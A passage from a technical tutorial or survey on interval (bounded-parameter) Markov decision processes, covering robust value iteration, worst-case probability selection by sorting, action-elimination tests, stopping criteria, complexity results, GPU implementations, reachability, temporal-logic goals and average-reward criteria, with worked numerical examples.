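On the left side, the agent commits to a policy before nature chooses a model, whereas on the right side it sees the model first, so the right side is at least as large. Under rectangularity the two sides are equal, because no policy has a value above $\underline{V}(s)$ in $\underline{M}$, and the robust policy, which takes the action with the largest $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ in every state, achieves at least $\underline{V}(s)$ in every MDP of the set.

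The equality can fail when probabilities are linked and the agent must fix one action for each state. In the earlier example, where one number governs two actions, the left side is 55 and the right side is 75. An interval model treats the two actions separately, so its lower bound on the optimal value would be 55, which is too low.

### Finding nature's choice by sorting

Each update contains a small optimisation problem: find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ with the lowest or highest average value. Nature can solve it in three steps:

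1. Give every next state its lower bound, and subtract the total from 1 to find the probability that remains.
2. Sort the next states by value, from lowest to highest for the pessimistic update and from highest to lowest for the optimistic one.
3. Go through the list, raising each state to its upper bound, until the remaining probability runs out.

Suppose an action has three possible next states, with values 10, 4 and 0. The lower bounds on their transition probabilities sum to 0.4, so a probability of 0.6 remains to be distributed among them.

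| Value of next state | Interval | Pessimistic choice | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 3.6 | 7.2 |

In the pessimistic case, the state worth 0 receives 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound, and the state worth 4 receives the other 0.3. In the optimistic case, the state worth 10 receives 0.4 and the state worth 4 receives the remaining 0.2.

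Sorting works because moving probability from a better state to a worse one lowers the expected value. Such a move is possible whenever the better state has more probability than its lower bound and the worse state has less than its upper bound. The sorted distribution leaves no such pair of states, so it is the worst allowed distribution. The procedure doesn't need tightened bounds because it stops when the probabilities sum to 1, so it never uses an unreachable bound.

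Ordinary interval arithmetic would multiply each value by its lower probability bound to get $2.0+0.4+0=2.4$, and by its upper probability bound to get $6.0+2.0+0=8.0$. The resulting range for the expected value is correct but too wide, because the lower bounds sum to 0.4 and the upper bounds to 1.5, rather than 1.

With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-interval of the action runs from $1+0.9\times3.6=4.24$ to $1+0.9\times7.2=7.48$. Suppose a second action in the same state has a Q-interval from 5 to 5.5. Maximising the lower bound selects the second action, while maximising the upper bound selects the first. The state's optimal value therefore lies between 5 and 7.48.

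The example treats the values of the next states as known. In a full computation they are uncertain too, so the lower table uses lower values and the upper table uses upper values. The two tables may order the states differently, so the planner has to sort separately for each.

### Bounds on one policy and bounds on the optimum

Interval policy evaluation fixes a policy $\pi$ and asks how well it can do across the set. It drops the maximum over actions and repeats the update

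$$V(s) \leftarrow r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))} p\cdot V$$

for the lower bound, with a maximum in place of the minimum for the upper bound. According to *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, the result is the narrowest interval at each state that contains the policy's value in every MDP of the set. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, restate the underlying theorem: for any policy, one MDP in the set gives the lowest value at all states simultaneously, and another gives the highest.

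In the delivery robot's interval model, the customer is worth 10, the stairwell is worth 0, and the dock's value lies in between. If the robot always takes the short route, the worst-case probabilities are 0.75 for reaching the customer, 0.10 for returning to the dock and 0.15 for falling. The value $x$ at the dock then satisfies $x=0.9\,(7.5+0.10\,x)$, which gives 7.42. The best-case probabilities, in the same order, are 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, which give 8.67. The long route has no uncertain transitions, so its value is always 8.10.

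| Quantity at the dock | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Value of always taking the short route | 7.42 | 8.67 |
| Value of always taking the long route | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Optimal Q-value of the short route | 7.48 | 8.67 |
| Optimal Q-value of the long route | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Optimal value | 8.10 | 8.67 |

The lower bound on the Q-value of the short route exceeds the lower bound on the value of always taking that route, because the Q-value is for taking the short route once and then following the best policy. Under that policy, the robot switches to the long route if its wheels spin and it returns to the dock.

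The range from 8.10 to 8.67 covers what the best policy would earn if the designer knew the true probabilities. It doesn't describe any policy in the table, since always taking the short route can earn as little as 7.42 and always taking the long route never earns 8.67. Finding out what a particular robot will earn requires interval policy evaluation instead.

### Ranking policies by intervals

Choosing the best policy requires a way to compare intervals that may overlap. For example, the interval from 7.42 to 8.67 has a higher upper end than the interval from 8.10 to 8.10, but a lower lower end. Givan, Leach and Dean defined two orderings, both of which treat higher values as better. The optimistic ordering ranks intervals by their upper ends and breaks ties by their lower ends, while the pessimistic ordering does the reverse. The optimistic ordering therefore ranks the interval from 5 to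 8 above the interval from 3 to 8, because their upper ends are equal and the first has the higher lower end.

Interval value iteration applies one of these orderings in every update. In the optimistic version, as Wu and Koutsoukos present it, the upper ends follow the ordinary optimistic update. For the lower ends, the agent may choose only among actions that tie for the highest upper end, while nature picks the worst probabilities. This gives the value interval of the policy an optimist would follow. For the robot, that interval is 7.42 to 8.67, while the pessimistic version gives 8.10 for both ends. The optimal value lies between the lower end from the pessimistic version and the upper end from the optimistic one.

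Tie-breaking needs care because rounding can turn an exact tie into a tiny difference, and the planner may then pick an action whose worst case is much poorer.

### Ruling actions out and proving them optimal

Bounds on the Q-function can sometimes identify bad or optimal actions before anyone knows the true probabilities. Van Hulst and colleagues give a test for each. An action $a$ is suboptimal in state $s$ if

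$$\overline{Q}(s,a) < \underline{V}(s),$$

since even its best case is then worse than the worst case of some other action. An action is optimal if its lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound of every other action:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) \ge \max_{b\neq a}\overline{Q}(s,b).$$

The Q-intervals of the first two actions, 4.24 to 7.48 and 5 to 5.5, overlap, so neither test shows which action is better. A third action with an interval of 3 to 4.8 could be eliminated, because the second action guarantees at least 5. Eliminating such an action reduces computation in later rounds and leaves both tables unchanged, since the action never attains the maximum in either.

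Narrower bounds identify the optimal action in more cases. If the second action's interval ran from 7.6 to 7.9, the first action's upper bound of 7.48 would prove the second optimal. Interval arithmetic would give the first action an upper bound of $1+0.9\times8.0=8.2$, which exceeds 7.6, so it could not show which action is optimal.

The tests can't yet determine the robot's best route either. If an inspection showed that the short route's fall probability is at least 0.10, that route's best-case value would drop to 8.01. This is below the long route's 8.10, so the long route would be optimal in every MDP in the set.

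One action can be better than another in every MDP even when their Q-intervals overlap. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, whose value lies between 0 and 10, and the first also gives an immediate reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, their Q-intervals run from 1 to 10 and from 0 to 9. The first action is better by exactly 1 in every MDP, but the tests can't detect this because they compare the best case of one action with the worst case of the other. An action can also be suboptimal even when the optimist and the pessimist both choose it. Both prefer an interval from 4 to 8 over one from 3 to 7, but the actual values could be 4 and 7.

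Bounds tend to be wider when the discount factor is close to 1, because uncertainty accumulates over the steps as estimation errors do. Let $m$ be the largest amount of probability that nature can move between next states in one step, and let $R$ be the largest difference between two values in the pessimistic table. Then no Q-interval is wider than $\gamma mR/(1-\gamma)$. With $m=0.05$ and $R=10$, this limit is 4.5 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 49.5 for $\gamma=0.99$.

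### Stopping before the tables settle

A planner has to stop after finitely many iterations, and its estimates at that point may not be valid bounds. If all values start at zero, the successive upper estimates for the robot's short route are 0, 8.28, 8.65 and 8.67. These approach the upper bound from below, so if the planner stopped at 8.28, the true value could be higher than the reported bound.

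If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the planner can initialize the lower table to $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and the upper table to $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The first round can't decrease any entry in the lower table or increase any in the upper one, and by monotonicity no later round can either. Every intermediate pair of tables then encloses the optimal Q-function, so the planner can apply both tests without waiting for convergence.

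In *Analysis of Markov Decision Processes under Parameter Uncertainty Online Companion*, Buchholz, Dohndorf and Scheftelowitsch stop value iteration when the largest change in an iteration falls below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which leaves an error below $\varepsilon/2$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold is about 0.0056. Subtracting $\varepsilon/2$ from the lower table and adding it to the upper one gives valid bounds from any starting point, apart from rounding errors.

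*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) approximates the pessimistic value, here the probability of reaching a goal, from below and above. It uses two tables, which start at 0 and 1 respectively in every state whose value isn't already known. Both tables assume the transition probabilities that are worst for the agent. Unlike the gap between $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$, which reflects uncertainty about the transition probabilities, the gap between these tables measures how much computation remains.

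### The cost of an exact solution

Sorting $n$ next states takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations, and assigning the probability takes $n$ more. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares a sorting method of this kind with linear programming, which needs on the order of $n^{3.5}L$ operations, where $L$ measures the number of digits in the input. With 1,000 next states, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 operations for sorting and 30 billion times $L$ for linear programming. Sorting isn't necessary, since at most one next state ends up strictly between its bounds and a selection algorithm can find it in linear time. The order depends only on the current values, so a single sort can also be used for every state and action in a round.

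Value iteration brings the error below any chosen threshold but may never reach the exact answer, and an error of 0.01 is large if the true value is 0.001. Policy iteration can reach the exact answer. It evaluates a policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and stops when the policy no longer changes. In an interval MDP, each evaluation requires solving a second optimisation problem, which is to find the transition probabilities within the intervals that are worst for the policy.

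Buchholz and colleagues describe two ways to organise this. The first updates nature's reply repeatedly until the policy's values converge, and only then improves the policy. The second updates nature's reply once per round, so each round takes less computation. However, it stops when the agent's policy repeats, even if nature's reply is still changing, so the final values may be above the true worst case. White and Eldeib had earlier adapted modified policy iteration, which evaluates each policy only approximately, to transition probabilities constrained by linear inequalities.

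For ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the number of states and actions and doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues extended the result to interval sets in which all the intervals for a given state and action extend the same distance on either side of their estimates, except where they are cut off at 0 or 1. They also found a gap in an earlier claim that such models can be solved in polynomial time. The claim relied on treating each corner of nature's set as a separate action, but there can be exponentially many corners. With 20 next states, each estimated at 0.05 ± 0.01, the set has 184,756 corners. Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, later proved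 a stronger version of a combinatorial theorem that Asadi and colleagues used in their proof.

A second paper, by Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, improved these bounds and extended them. For $n$ states, $m$ actions and a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds grows at most as follows:

| Computation | Earlier 2026 paper | Later 2026 paper |
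|---|---|---|
| Improving the agent's policy, given nature's worst replies | $nm$, for equal-width intervals | $nm$, for any closed and bounded set |
| Finding nature's worst reply, equal-width intervals | $n^4\log^2 n$ | $n^3\log^2 n$ |
| Finding nature's worst reply, $L_1$ distance bound | No result | $n^3\log^2 n$ |

The robot's intervals have widths of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, so only the first row covers them. When the widths differ, a linear program of polynomial size can find the worst-case transition probabilities. The whole computation therefore takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, but the number of digits may affect the running time.

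Fixing the discount factor matters because the bound for improving the agent's policy contains the factor $\log(1-\gamma)/\log\gamma$, which is 22 for $\gamma=0.9$, 458 for $\gamma=0.99$ and about 6,900 for $\gamma=0.999$. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* says it is unknown whether policy iteration for ordinary MDPs is polynomial when the discount factor is part of the input. But a 2012 conference paper already had the title *The complexity of policy iteration is exponential for discounted Markov decision processes*. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which cites it, reports a negative result even for deterministic models. Negative results for policy iteration carry over to interval MDPs because an ordinary MDP is an interval MDP whose lower and upper bounds coincide.

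These results don't rule out faster algorithms of other kinds. Linear programming computes the optimistic bound in polynomial time for any discount factor, because the agent and nature have the same objective and so act as a single player. The pessimistic bound is harder to compute because the problem includes solving two-player games in which opponents take turns, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for those games when the discount factor is part of the input.

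The shape of nature's set also affects how hard the worst case is to compute. If the set is a ball in Euclidean distance, the exact worst case can involve sums of square roots. No polynomial algorithm is known for deciding whether such a sum exceeds a given integer, a problem open since 1976. The later 2026 paper proves that computing the worst case is at least as hard as this problem, and it proves similar results for the other $L_p$ distances with integer $p > 1$. Intervals and $L_1$ bounds avoid the difficulty because their sets have flat sides.

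### Running the updates in parallel

Within one round, each state's update doesn't depend on the others, so a computer can perform them at the same time. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) also splits up the work inside each update so that it runs efficiently on a graphics processor (GPU). It sorts the next states with a parallel algorithm, then uses running totals to distribute probability among them instead of handling them one by one.

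In the pessimistic case of the earlier example, the gaps between lower and upper bounds, in sorted order, are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. Their running totals are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, and nature has 0.6 of additional probability to distribute. The second state receives 0.3, which is 0.6 minus the first total, and the third receives no additional probability because the second total exceeds 0.6. Given the totals, an algorithm can compute every state's share at the same time. A parallel algorithm computes the totals themselves in $O(\log n)$ steps instead of $O(n)$.

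The developers compared their package with two existing tools, PRISM and bmdp-tool, on 35 models from the literature, with between 15 and 48 million transitions. Each run computed the highest guaranteed probability of reaching a goal within 200 steps. On the largest model, the computation times were:

| Software | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 |
| PRISM | 1,235 |
| IntervalMDP.jl on the main processor | 372 |
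| IntervalMDP.jl on a GPU | 30 |

The GPU version was 228 times as fast as bmdp-tool and 41 times as fast as PRISM. The CPU version was already 18 times as fast as bmdp-tool, so much of the gain over that tool doesn't come from the GPU. On models with fewer than about 25,000 transitions, the overhead of using the GPU outweighed its benefit. The times exclude loading the files. The tests didn't cover discounted rewards, which the package also supports. The sorting step is the same for these, but the number of iterations depends on the discount factor and the required accuracy.

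Mathiesen and colleagues also describe memory as a common bottleneck for interval tools. Their package stores only the transitions that can occur. It needed 4.88 GB for the largest model, compared with 5.38 GB for bmdp-tool and 6.32 GB for PRISM. The graphics card in the tests had 6 GB of memory.

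## Convergence without a discount factor

Discounting does not suit every problem. A safety engineer may want the probability that a robot ever reaches its goal, however long it takes. A factory manager may care about a machine's average output per hour over years of use. Both criteria set the discount factor to 1, and the Bellman updates then no longer bring every pair of tables closer together. For example, if a state's only action earns nothing and leaves the process where it is, the update does not change that state's value. Two tables that give the state values of 0 and 1 will still differ by 1 there after any number of updates. Convergence therefore needs a separate proof for each criterion.

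### The probability of reaching a goal

Wu and Koutsoukos turn the probability of reaching a goal into a total reward. They give each goal state a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0. Each goal state leads to an added terminal state, which earns nothing and which the process never leaves. The process can collect the reward only once, so the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. The pessimistic update keeps the goal's value at 1 and sets every other value to

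$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} p\cdot V.$$

Wu and Koutsoukos prove convergence for all interval models with non-negative rewards and finite expected totals. The iteration starts with a value of zero for every state. Because no reward is negative, monotonicity ensures that the values never fall. They are also bounded, so they converge to a limit, and this limit is a fixed point. Any other non-negative fixed point $V$ is at least as large as the initial zeros. Each round preserves this inequality by monotonicity and leaves $V$ unchanged, so the limit is the smallest non-negative solution. They write out the proof for the optimistic bound and leave the pessimistic one to the reader as analogous.

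The smallest solution is also the correct one. Each round gives the highest probability of success that the agent can guarantee within a certain number of steps, so the limit can't exceed what the agent can guarantee without a time limit. Conversely, for any non-negative fixed point $V$, nature can keep the probability of success from exceeding $V$ at the start by always choosing the distribution that minimises $p\cdot V$. The expected value of $V$ then never rises during a run, whatever the agent does. Since $V$ is 1 at the goal, the chance of reaching it is at most $V$ at the start.

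### A lower bound of 0.001 and a lower bound of 0

Suppose a robot has to push open a stiff door. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failure the robot is still in front of the door and can try again. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the far side.

| Interval for $p$ | Guaranteed probability of ever getting through | Guaranteed discounted value, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
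| 0.001 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.019 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

If the lower bound on $p$ is 0.001, the probability that the robot is still waiting after $n$ attempts is at most $0.999^n$. This tends to 0, so the robot gets through with probability 1 for every $p$ in the interval. If the lower bound is 0, nature can choose $p=0$, and the door never opens.

The discounted value is only slightly higher at $p=0.001$ than at $p=0$, where it is 0. At $p=0.001$ it solves $x = 0.95\,(0.001+0.999\,x)$, which gives 0.019, because the reward usually comes so late that discounting removes most of its value. The probability of ever getting through is 1 at $p=0.001$, but it ignores time. The robot needs 1,000 attempts on average, and a battery that lasts for 100 attempts gives it a chance of less than 10%. An engineer who enters a lower bound of 0 when she means "very small" also changes the probability of ever getting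 through from 1 to 0.

### End components and multiple solutions

With an interval from 0 to 0.1, the update in front of the door is

$$x \leftarrow \min_{0\le p\le 0.1}\,\big(p+(1-p)\,x\big) = x$$

for any $x$ between 0 and 1. Every number in that range is a fixed point, and only iteration from zero finds the correct one. The cause is an end component, a set of states in which some choice of actions can keep the process forever. Here nature creates it by setting $p$ to 0.

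The agent's own choices can also create a loop that gives the value equations more than one solution, even when the agent knows all the probabilities. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example with two states, $s$ and $s'$. The agent can move back and forth between them, or leave through an action that reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in failure. If the exit is in $s'$, the equations are $V(s)=V(s')$ and $V(s')=\max\{V(s),\,0.5\}$. The true value of both states is 0.5, but any shared value from 0.5 to 1 solves the equations. If both values start at 1, they stay there because each update copies the value of the other state.

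Haddad and Monmege remove the false solutions by changing the model. To compute the highest probability of reaching the goal, they merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that may leave it. The two states become one state with a single action and a value of 0.5. Components that no action can leave become a losing state with value 0. The algorithm that finds the components deletes every action that may lead outside the current set, then splits the remaining states into groups whose members can all reach one another. It repeats both steps on each group until nothing changes, which takes polynomial time.

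### A contraction in a weighted distance

After this merging, Wu and Koutsoukos can recover a contraction by using a weighted distance. They sort the states into layers so that every action from a state in the first layer has a positive chance of entering the terminal state, and every action from a state in layer $i$ has a positive chance of entering the terminal state or a lower layer. Each state in layer $i$ gets the weight $w_i = 1-\eta^{2i}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest positive transition probability. The distance between two tables is the largest difference between their entries after dividing each difference by the state's weight.

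Consider a state in layer $i$. With probability at least $\eta$, the next state has a weight of at most $w_{i-1}$, and no weight exceeds 1. The average weight of the next state is therefore at most

$$1-\eta\,(1-w_{i-1}) = 1-\eta^{2i-1},$$

which is smaller than $w_i$. With $m$ layers, each round multiplies the weighted distance by at most

$$\frac{1-\eta^{2m-1}}{1-\eta^{2m}} < 1.$$

The paper assumes that the terminal state is accessible from every other state. The proof requires the stronger condition that every action has a chance of moving the process closer to the terminal state. A state with one action that leads to the terminal state and another that leaves the process where it is satisfies the first condition but not the second. Merging end components removes such cases.

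The factor can be very close to 1. It is 0.999001 for the door, and with ten layers and $\eta=0.1$ it differs from 1 by about $10^{-19}$. Wu and Koutsoukos's conclusion that the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the model doesn't follow from such a factor, and a simple chain contradicts it. Suppose the process must produce 20 heads in a row, and each tail sends it back to the start. It eventually succeeds with probability 1, but needs about two million tosses on average. After 1,000 rounds of iteration from zero, the value at the start is still below 0.001, although the model has only about 20 states.

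### Knowing when to stop

Many programs stop value iteration when the largest change in a round falls below a threshold. At the door, with $p$ between 0.001 and 0.1, the first round raises the value from 0 to 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01, the program stops there and reports 0.001 when the correct answer is 1.

Haddad and Monmege found the same failure in PRISM. Their test model is a chain of 21 states. The process starts in the middle and moves towards either end with equal probability. Each further step succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns the process to the middle, so by symmetry it reaches a given end with probability 0.5. PRISM stopped at 0.00098 after 10 rounds with a threshold of 0.001 on the absolute change, and at 0.198 after 780 rounds with a threshold on the relative change. It reported convergence both times. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*,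 Baier, Klein and colleagues ran a similar model with 41 states. PRISM returned 0.194 and another tool, MRMC, returned 0.

The remedy is to iterate from above too, with a second table that starts at 1 in every state except the losing one. Once the end components are merged, the equations have a single solution, both tables converge to it, and the gap between them limits the error. At the door, the lower table reads $1-0.999^n$ after $n$ rounds and the upper one stays at 1, so the gap falls below 0.01 after 4,603 rounds. Haddad and Monmege prove that the number of rounds never exceeds

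$$I\,\left\lceil \frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log(1-\eta^{I})}\right\rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap and $I$ is the number of layers. For the door the formula gives exactly 4,603. Their own program needed 10,548 rounds on the chain of 21 states and returned an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. A planner interested in only one starting state can stop as soon as the gap at that state is small enough, which may happen much earlier.

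Expected costs are harder to enclose than probabilities because they have no obvious upper limit such as 1. In the door example, the expected number of attempts ranges from 10 to 1,000, and with a lower bound of 0 on $p$ it has no finite maximum. Baier and colleagues assume that every policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and compute starting bounds from how often a policy can return to each state. Even when the upper table is correct, an update can raise some of its entries. In an example with true values of 12, 6 and 0, one update turns the upper table 14, 10, 0 into 16, 7, 0. Baier and colleagues therefore keep the smaller of the old and new values for each entry of the upper table, and the larger for each entry of the lower table.

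### Intervals that include zero

Haddad and Monmege also extend their method to interval MDPs, but with a single player choosing both the actions and the probabilities. This covers the optimistic bound but not the case where nature chooses the probabilities against the agent.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies the contest and finds that the answer depends on the support, the set of transitions with positive probability. It calls an interval MDP stable if every interval either has a positive lower bound or allows only the value 0. All MDPs in the set then have the same possible transitions, and nature can change only their probabilities. The transition graph alone determines where the agent can guarantee success with probability 1 and where it has no chance. For the door with a lower bound of 0.001, checking this graph gives the answer 1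 without any iteration. In an unstable model, nature can remove transitions, so the graph is not fixed.

Merging end components works in a stable model even against an opposing nature, because an agent inside a component can reach any of its exits with probability 1 whatever probabilities nature picks. The 2026 algorithm instead leaves the non-winning components in place and multiplies the upper table by a factor $\alpha$ slightly below 1 in every round. In one example, the upper value stays at 1 without this factor, while the lower value settles at 0.1. The algorithm stops when the upper table no longer exceeds the lower one, and returns the lower table. This table is always a valid lower bound, and it comes as close to the true value as desired if $\alpha$ is close enough to 1.

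How close $\alpha$ must be to 1 depends on the model. Suppose each attempt at the door leads to the goal with probability 0.0005, leads into a stairwell with probability 0.0005, and otherwise changes nothing. The true probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. With $\alpha=0.99$, the two tables meet after 246 rounds and the algorithm returns 0.109. With $\alpha=0.9999$, it returns 0.475. So unlike a small gap in Haddad and Monmege's method, the tables meeting doesn't guarantee that the result is accurate.

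A second algorithm in the same paper does not use a discount factor. It fixes nature's probabilities, computes the agent's best policy against them with a linear program, and then updates nature's probabilities by sorting the next states. It repeats these steps until the values stop falling. On a model with 1,600 states, the values settled after about five repetitions. With exact arithmetic, the result is exact for stable models, but the method can fail on others. For example, if $p$ may lie between 0 and 0.1 and nature starts with 0.1, the values on both sides of the door are 1. Lowering $p$ then leaves the expected value of the next state unchanged, so the algorithm may stop at 1 although the guaranteed probability is 0.

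### Goals in temporal logic

Many tasks involve more than reaching a state once, such as when a robot may have to return to its dock repeatedly without ever entering the stairwell. Linear temporal logic expresses such requirements as formulas. A verification tool translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks which parts of the task are done, and adds the automaton's state to the state of the MDP. For an ordinary MDP, the tool then finds end components in which the agent can fulfil the requirement forever and maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

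The same two steps work for stable interval MDPs, but in unstable ones they can underestimate the probability of success the agent can guarantee. The 2026 paper gives an example of a state with two actions. The first reaches a region of certain success with probability 1/3. Always taking the second guarantees success with probability at least 2/3. Nature can send the agent back to the same state every time, so it may never reach that region, but returning forever also fulfils the requirement.

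*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) solves the general case as a game. The agent picks an action, nature picks a corner of the set of allowed distributions, and chance picks the next state. The number of corners, and therefore the size of the game, can grow exponentially, and the method for the pessimistic bound takes time exponential in the size of the game. A polynomial-time algorithm computes the optimistic bound without listing the corners.

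They tested the game on a grid of six cells, where an unknown force pulls a robot towards two red cells in the bottom row:

| Requirement | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the upper right cell | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Visit green cells infinitely often and red cells only finitely often | 0 | 0.7 |
| Visit red cells infinitely often only if green cells are too | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The gaps come mainly from the cell between the two red ones. From there, the robot's chance of moving up may be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If it is 0, the robot stays in that cell forever, which violates the first two requirements but satisfies the third.

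Weininger and colleagues also show that these bounds are the same whether nature fixes the probabilities once or can change them at every step. The result applies to the model with the automaton's state added, so one original transition can have different probabilities at different stages of the task, as with the boat.

The running time depends on the type of automaton. Nondeterministic automata let the agent choose among several possible moves, and they can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. Any automaton that gives correct answers on ordinary MDPs is sufficient for stable models, but unstable models need one whose choices remain correct against an opponent who reacts to them. With a suitable automaton, deciding where the guaranteed probability is 0 or 1 takes polynomial time for a stable model. For interval MDPs in general, the problem is EXPTIME-complete when requirements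 are given as nondeterministic Büchi automata. The experiments in the 2026 paper covered only stable models, with up to 7,200 states in one family and 14.9 million transitions in another.

### The long-run average reward

The long-run average reward is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the expected total reward over $n$ steps divided by $n$. Undiscounted value iteration has no finite limit here because the totals keep growing. For example, a machine that earns 1 per hour has totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The update also isn't a contraction. If two value tables differ by 5 in every entry, they still differ by 5 in every entry after the update.

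*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes with Average Reward Criterion* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) studies average reward through discounted problems with $\gamma$ close to 1. Multiplying the discounted value by $1-\gamma$ makes a steady reward of 1 per step worth 1 for every discount factor. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this scaled value of a fixed policy in a fixed MDP approaches the policy's average reward.

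Their first result is that the worst case for any discount factor is always one of finitely many extreme MDPs in the set. The order of the next states by value determines nature's choice, so each of the $n!$ possible orders of $n$ states yields one of these MDPs.

Some policy is therefore Blackwell-optimal, meaning that it is optimal for every discount factor $\gamma$ above some threshold. For a fixed policy and a fixed MDP, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points, so the ranking of the finitely many combinations of deterministic policies and corners of the set stops changing above some threshold. A policy that is robustly optimal for all discount factors above the threshold also maximises the guaranteed average reward. The same argument works for the optimistic bound. It would not work for a set with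 infinitely many corners, because the thresholds could get arbitrarily close to 1.

The threshold can be very high. Suppose the robot at the door can earn 0.5 per step by staying where it is, or push against the door for nothing and earn 1 per step once it is through. With $p$ of at least 0.001, the scaled value of pushing is guaranteed to be at least

$$\frac{0.001\,\gamma}{1-0.999\,\gamma}.$$

This is 0.09 at $\gamma=0.99$ and exceeds 0.5 only when $\gamma$ is above 0.999. A planner that approximates the average reward with a discount factor of 0.99 would choose 0.5 over a guaranteed average of 1.

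Since nobody knows the threshold in advance, Tewari and Bartlett raise the discount factor during the computation. With $\gamma_k=(k+1)/(k+2)$, which runs through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the pessimistic update is

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[(1-\gamma_k)\,r(s,a)+\gamma_k\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}p\cdot V_k\Big].$$

The table converges because the discount factor rises slowly enough. The first $k$ factors multiply to $1/(k+1)$, so the initial error shrinks to zero. The solution for the current discount factor moves by an amount of order $1/k^2$ in each round, since it changes at most in proportion to the change in $\gamma$. The error is therefore at most of order $(\log k)/k$. Multiplying the update by $k+2$ shows that $(k+1)V_k$ is the undiscounted total over $k$ steps, so the method is ordinary value iteration with the values divided by $k+1$.

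A machine earns 1 per hour while it works. In any hour, a working machine breaks down with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and a broken one returns to work with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case, with frequent breakdowns and slow repairs, gives an average of $0.4/(0.2+0.4)\approx 0.6667$ per hour. The best case, with rare breakdowns and fast repairs, gives $0.8/(0.05+0.8)\approx 0.941$. Starting with a working machine, the pessimistic estimate is 0.6566 after 10 rounds and 0.6656 after 100.

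The last change is misleading here too, since after 100 rounds it is about 0.00001 while the error is about 0.001. The undiscounted totals give a reliable rule. In any round, let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest increase in the total over all states. The update is monotone, and adding a constant to a table adds the same constant to the result, so the guaranteed average lies between $m$ and $M$ for every starting state. For the machine, these limits are 0.6666 and 0.6667 after 11 rounds. The two limits don't always meet, for instance when different starting states have different averages or when the process cycles through its states with a fixed period.

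### Average reward with fewer assumptions or less knowledge

Tewari and Bartlett's results hold for any finite interval MDP, but they require known intervals and a finite set of extreme MDPs. Work from 2025 covers other uncertainty sets and learning from samples, but it usually makes assumptions about how the process moves between states.

Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study the equation

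$$g+h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}p\cdot h\Big],$$

where $g$ is a single average for all states and $h(s)$ measures the advantage of starting in $s$. A solution need not exist, since the average may depend on where the process starts. They give conditions for its existence that concern how well one of the two players can move the process between states, and they determine when a solution yields the optimal average and an optimal policy.

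*Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) recovers a contraction by measuring distance in a way that ignores constant shifts. Estimating a policy's worst-case average reward to within $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that, under the policy and any model in the set, the process can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) makes a mixing assumption about the estimated model only, but requires nature's sets to be small enough. These sets limit a statistical divergence from the estimate rather than each probability separately.

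If an interval MDP has fixed support, all the MDPs in the set have the same possible transitions, so a planner can check Xu and colleagues' assumption for a given policy by inspecting a single graph. If some intervals include zero, setting some of those transition probabilities to zero may disconnect the graph, and the assumption can then fail for some MDPs in the set even though it holds for the estimated one.

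## Learning the intervals from data

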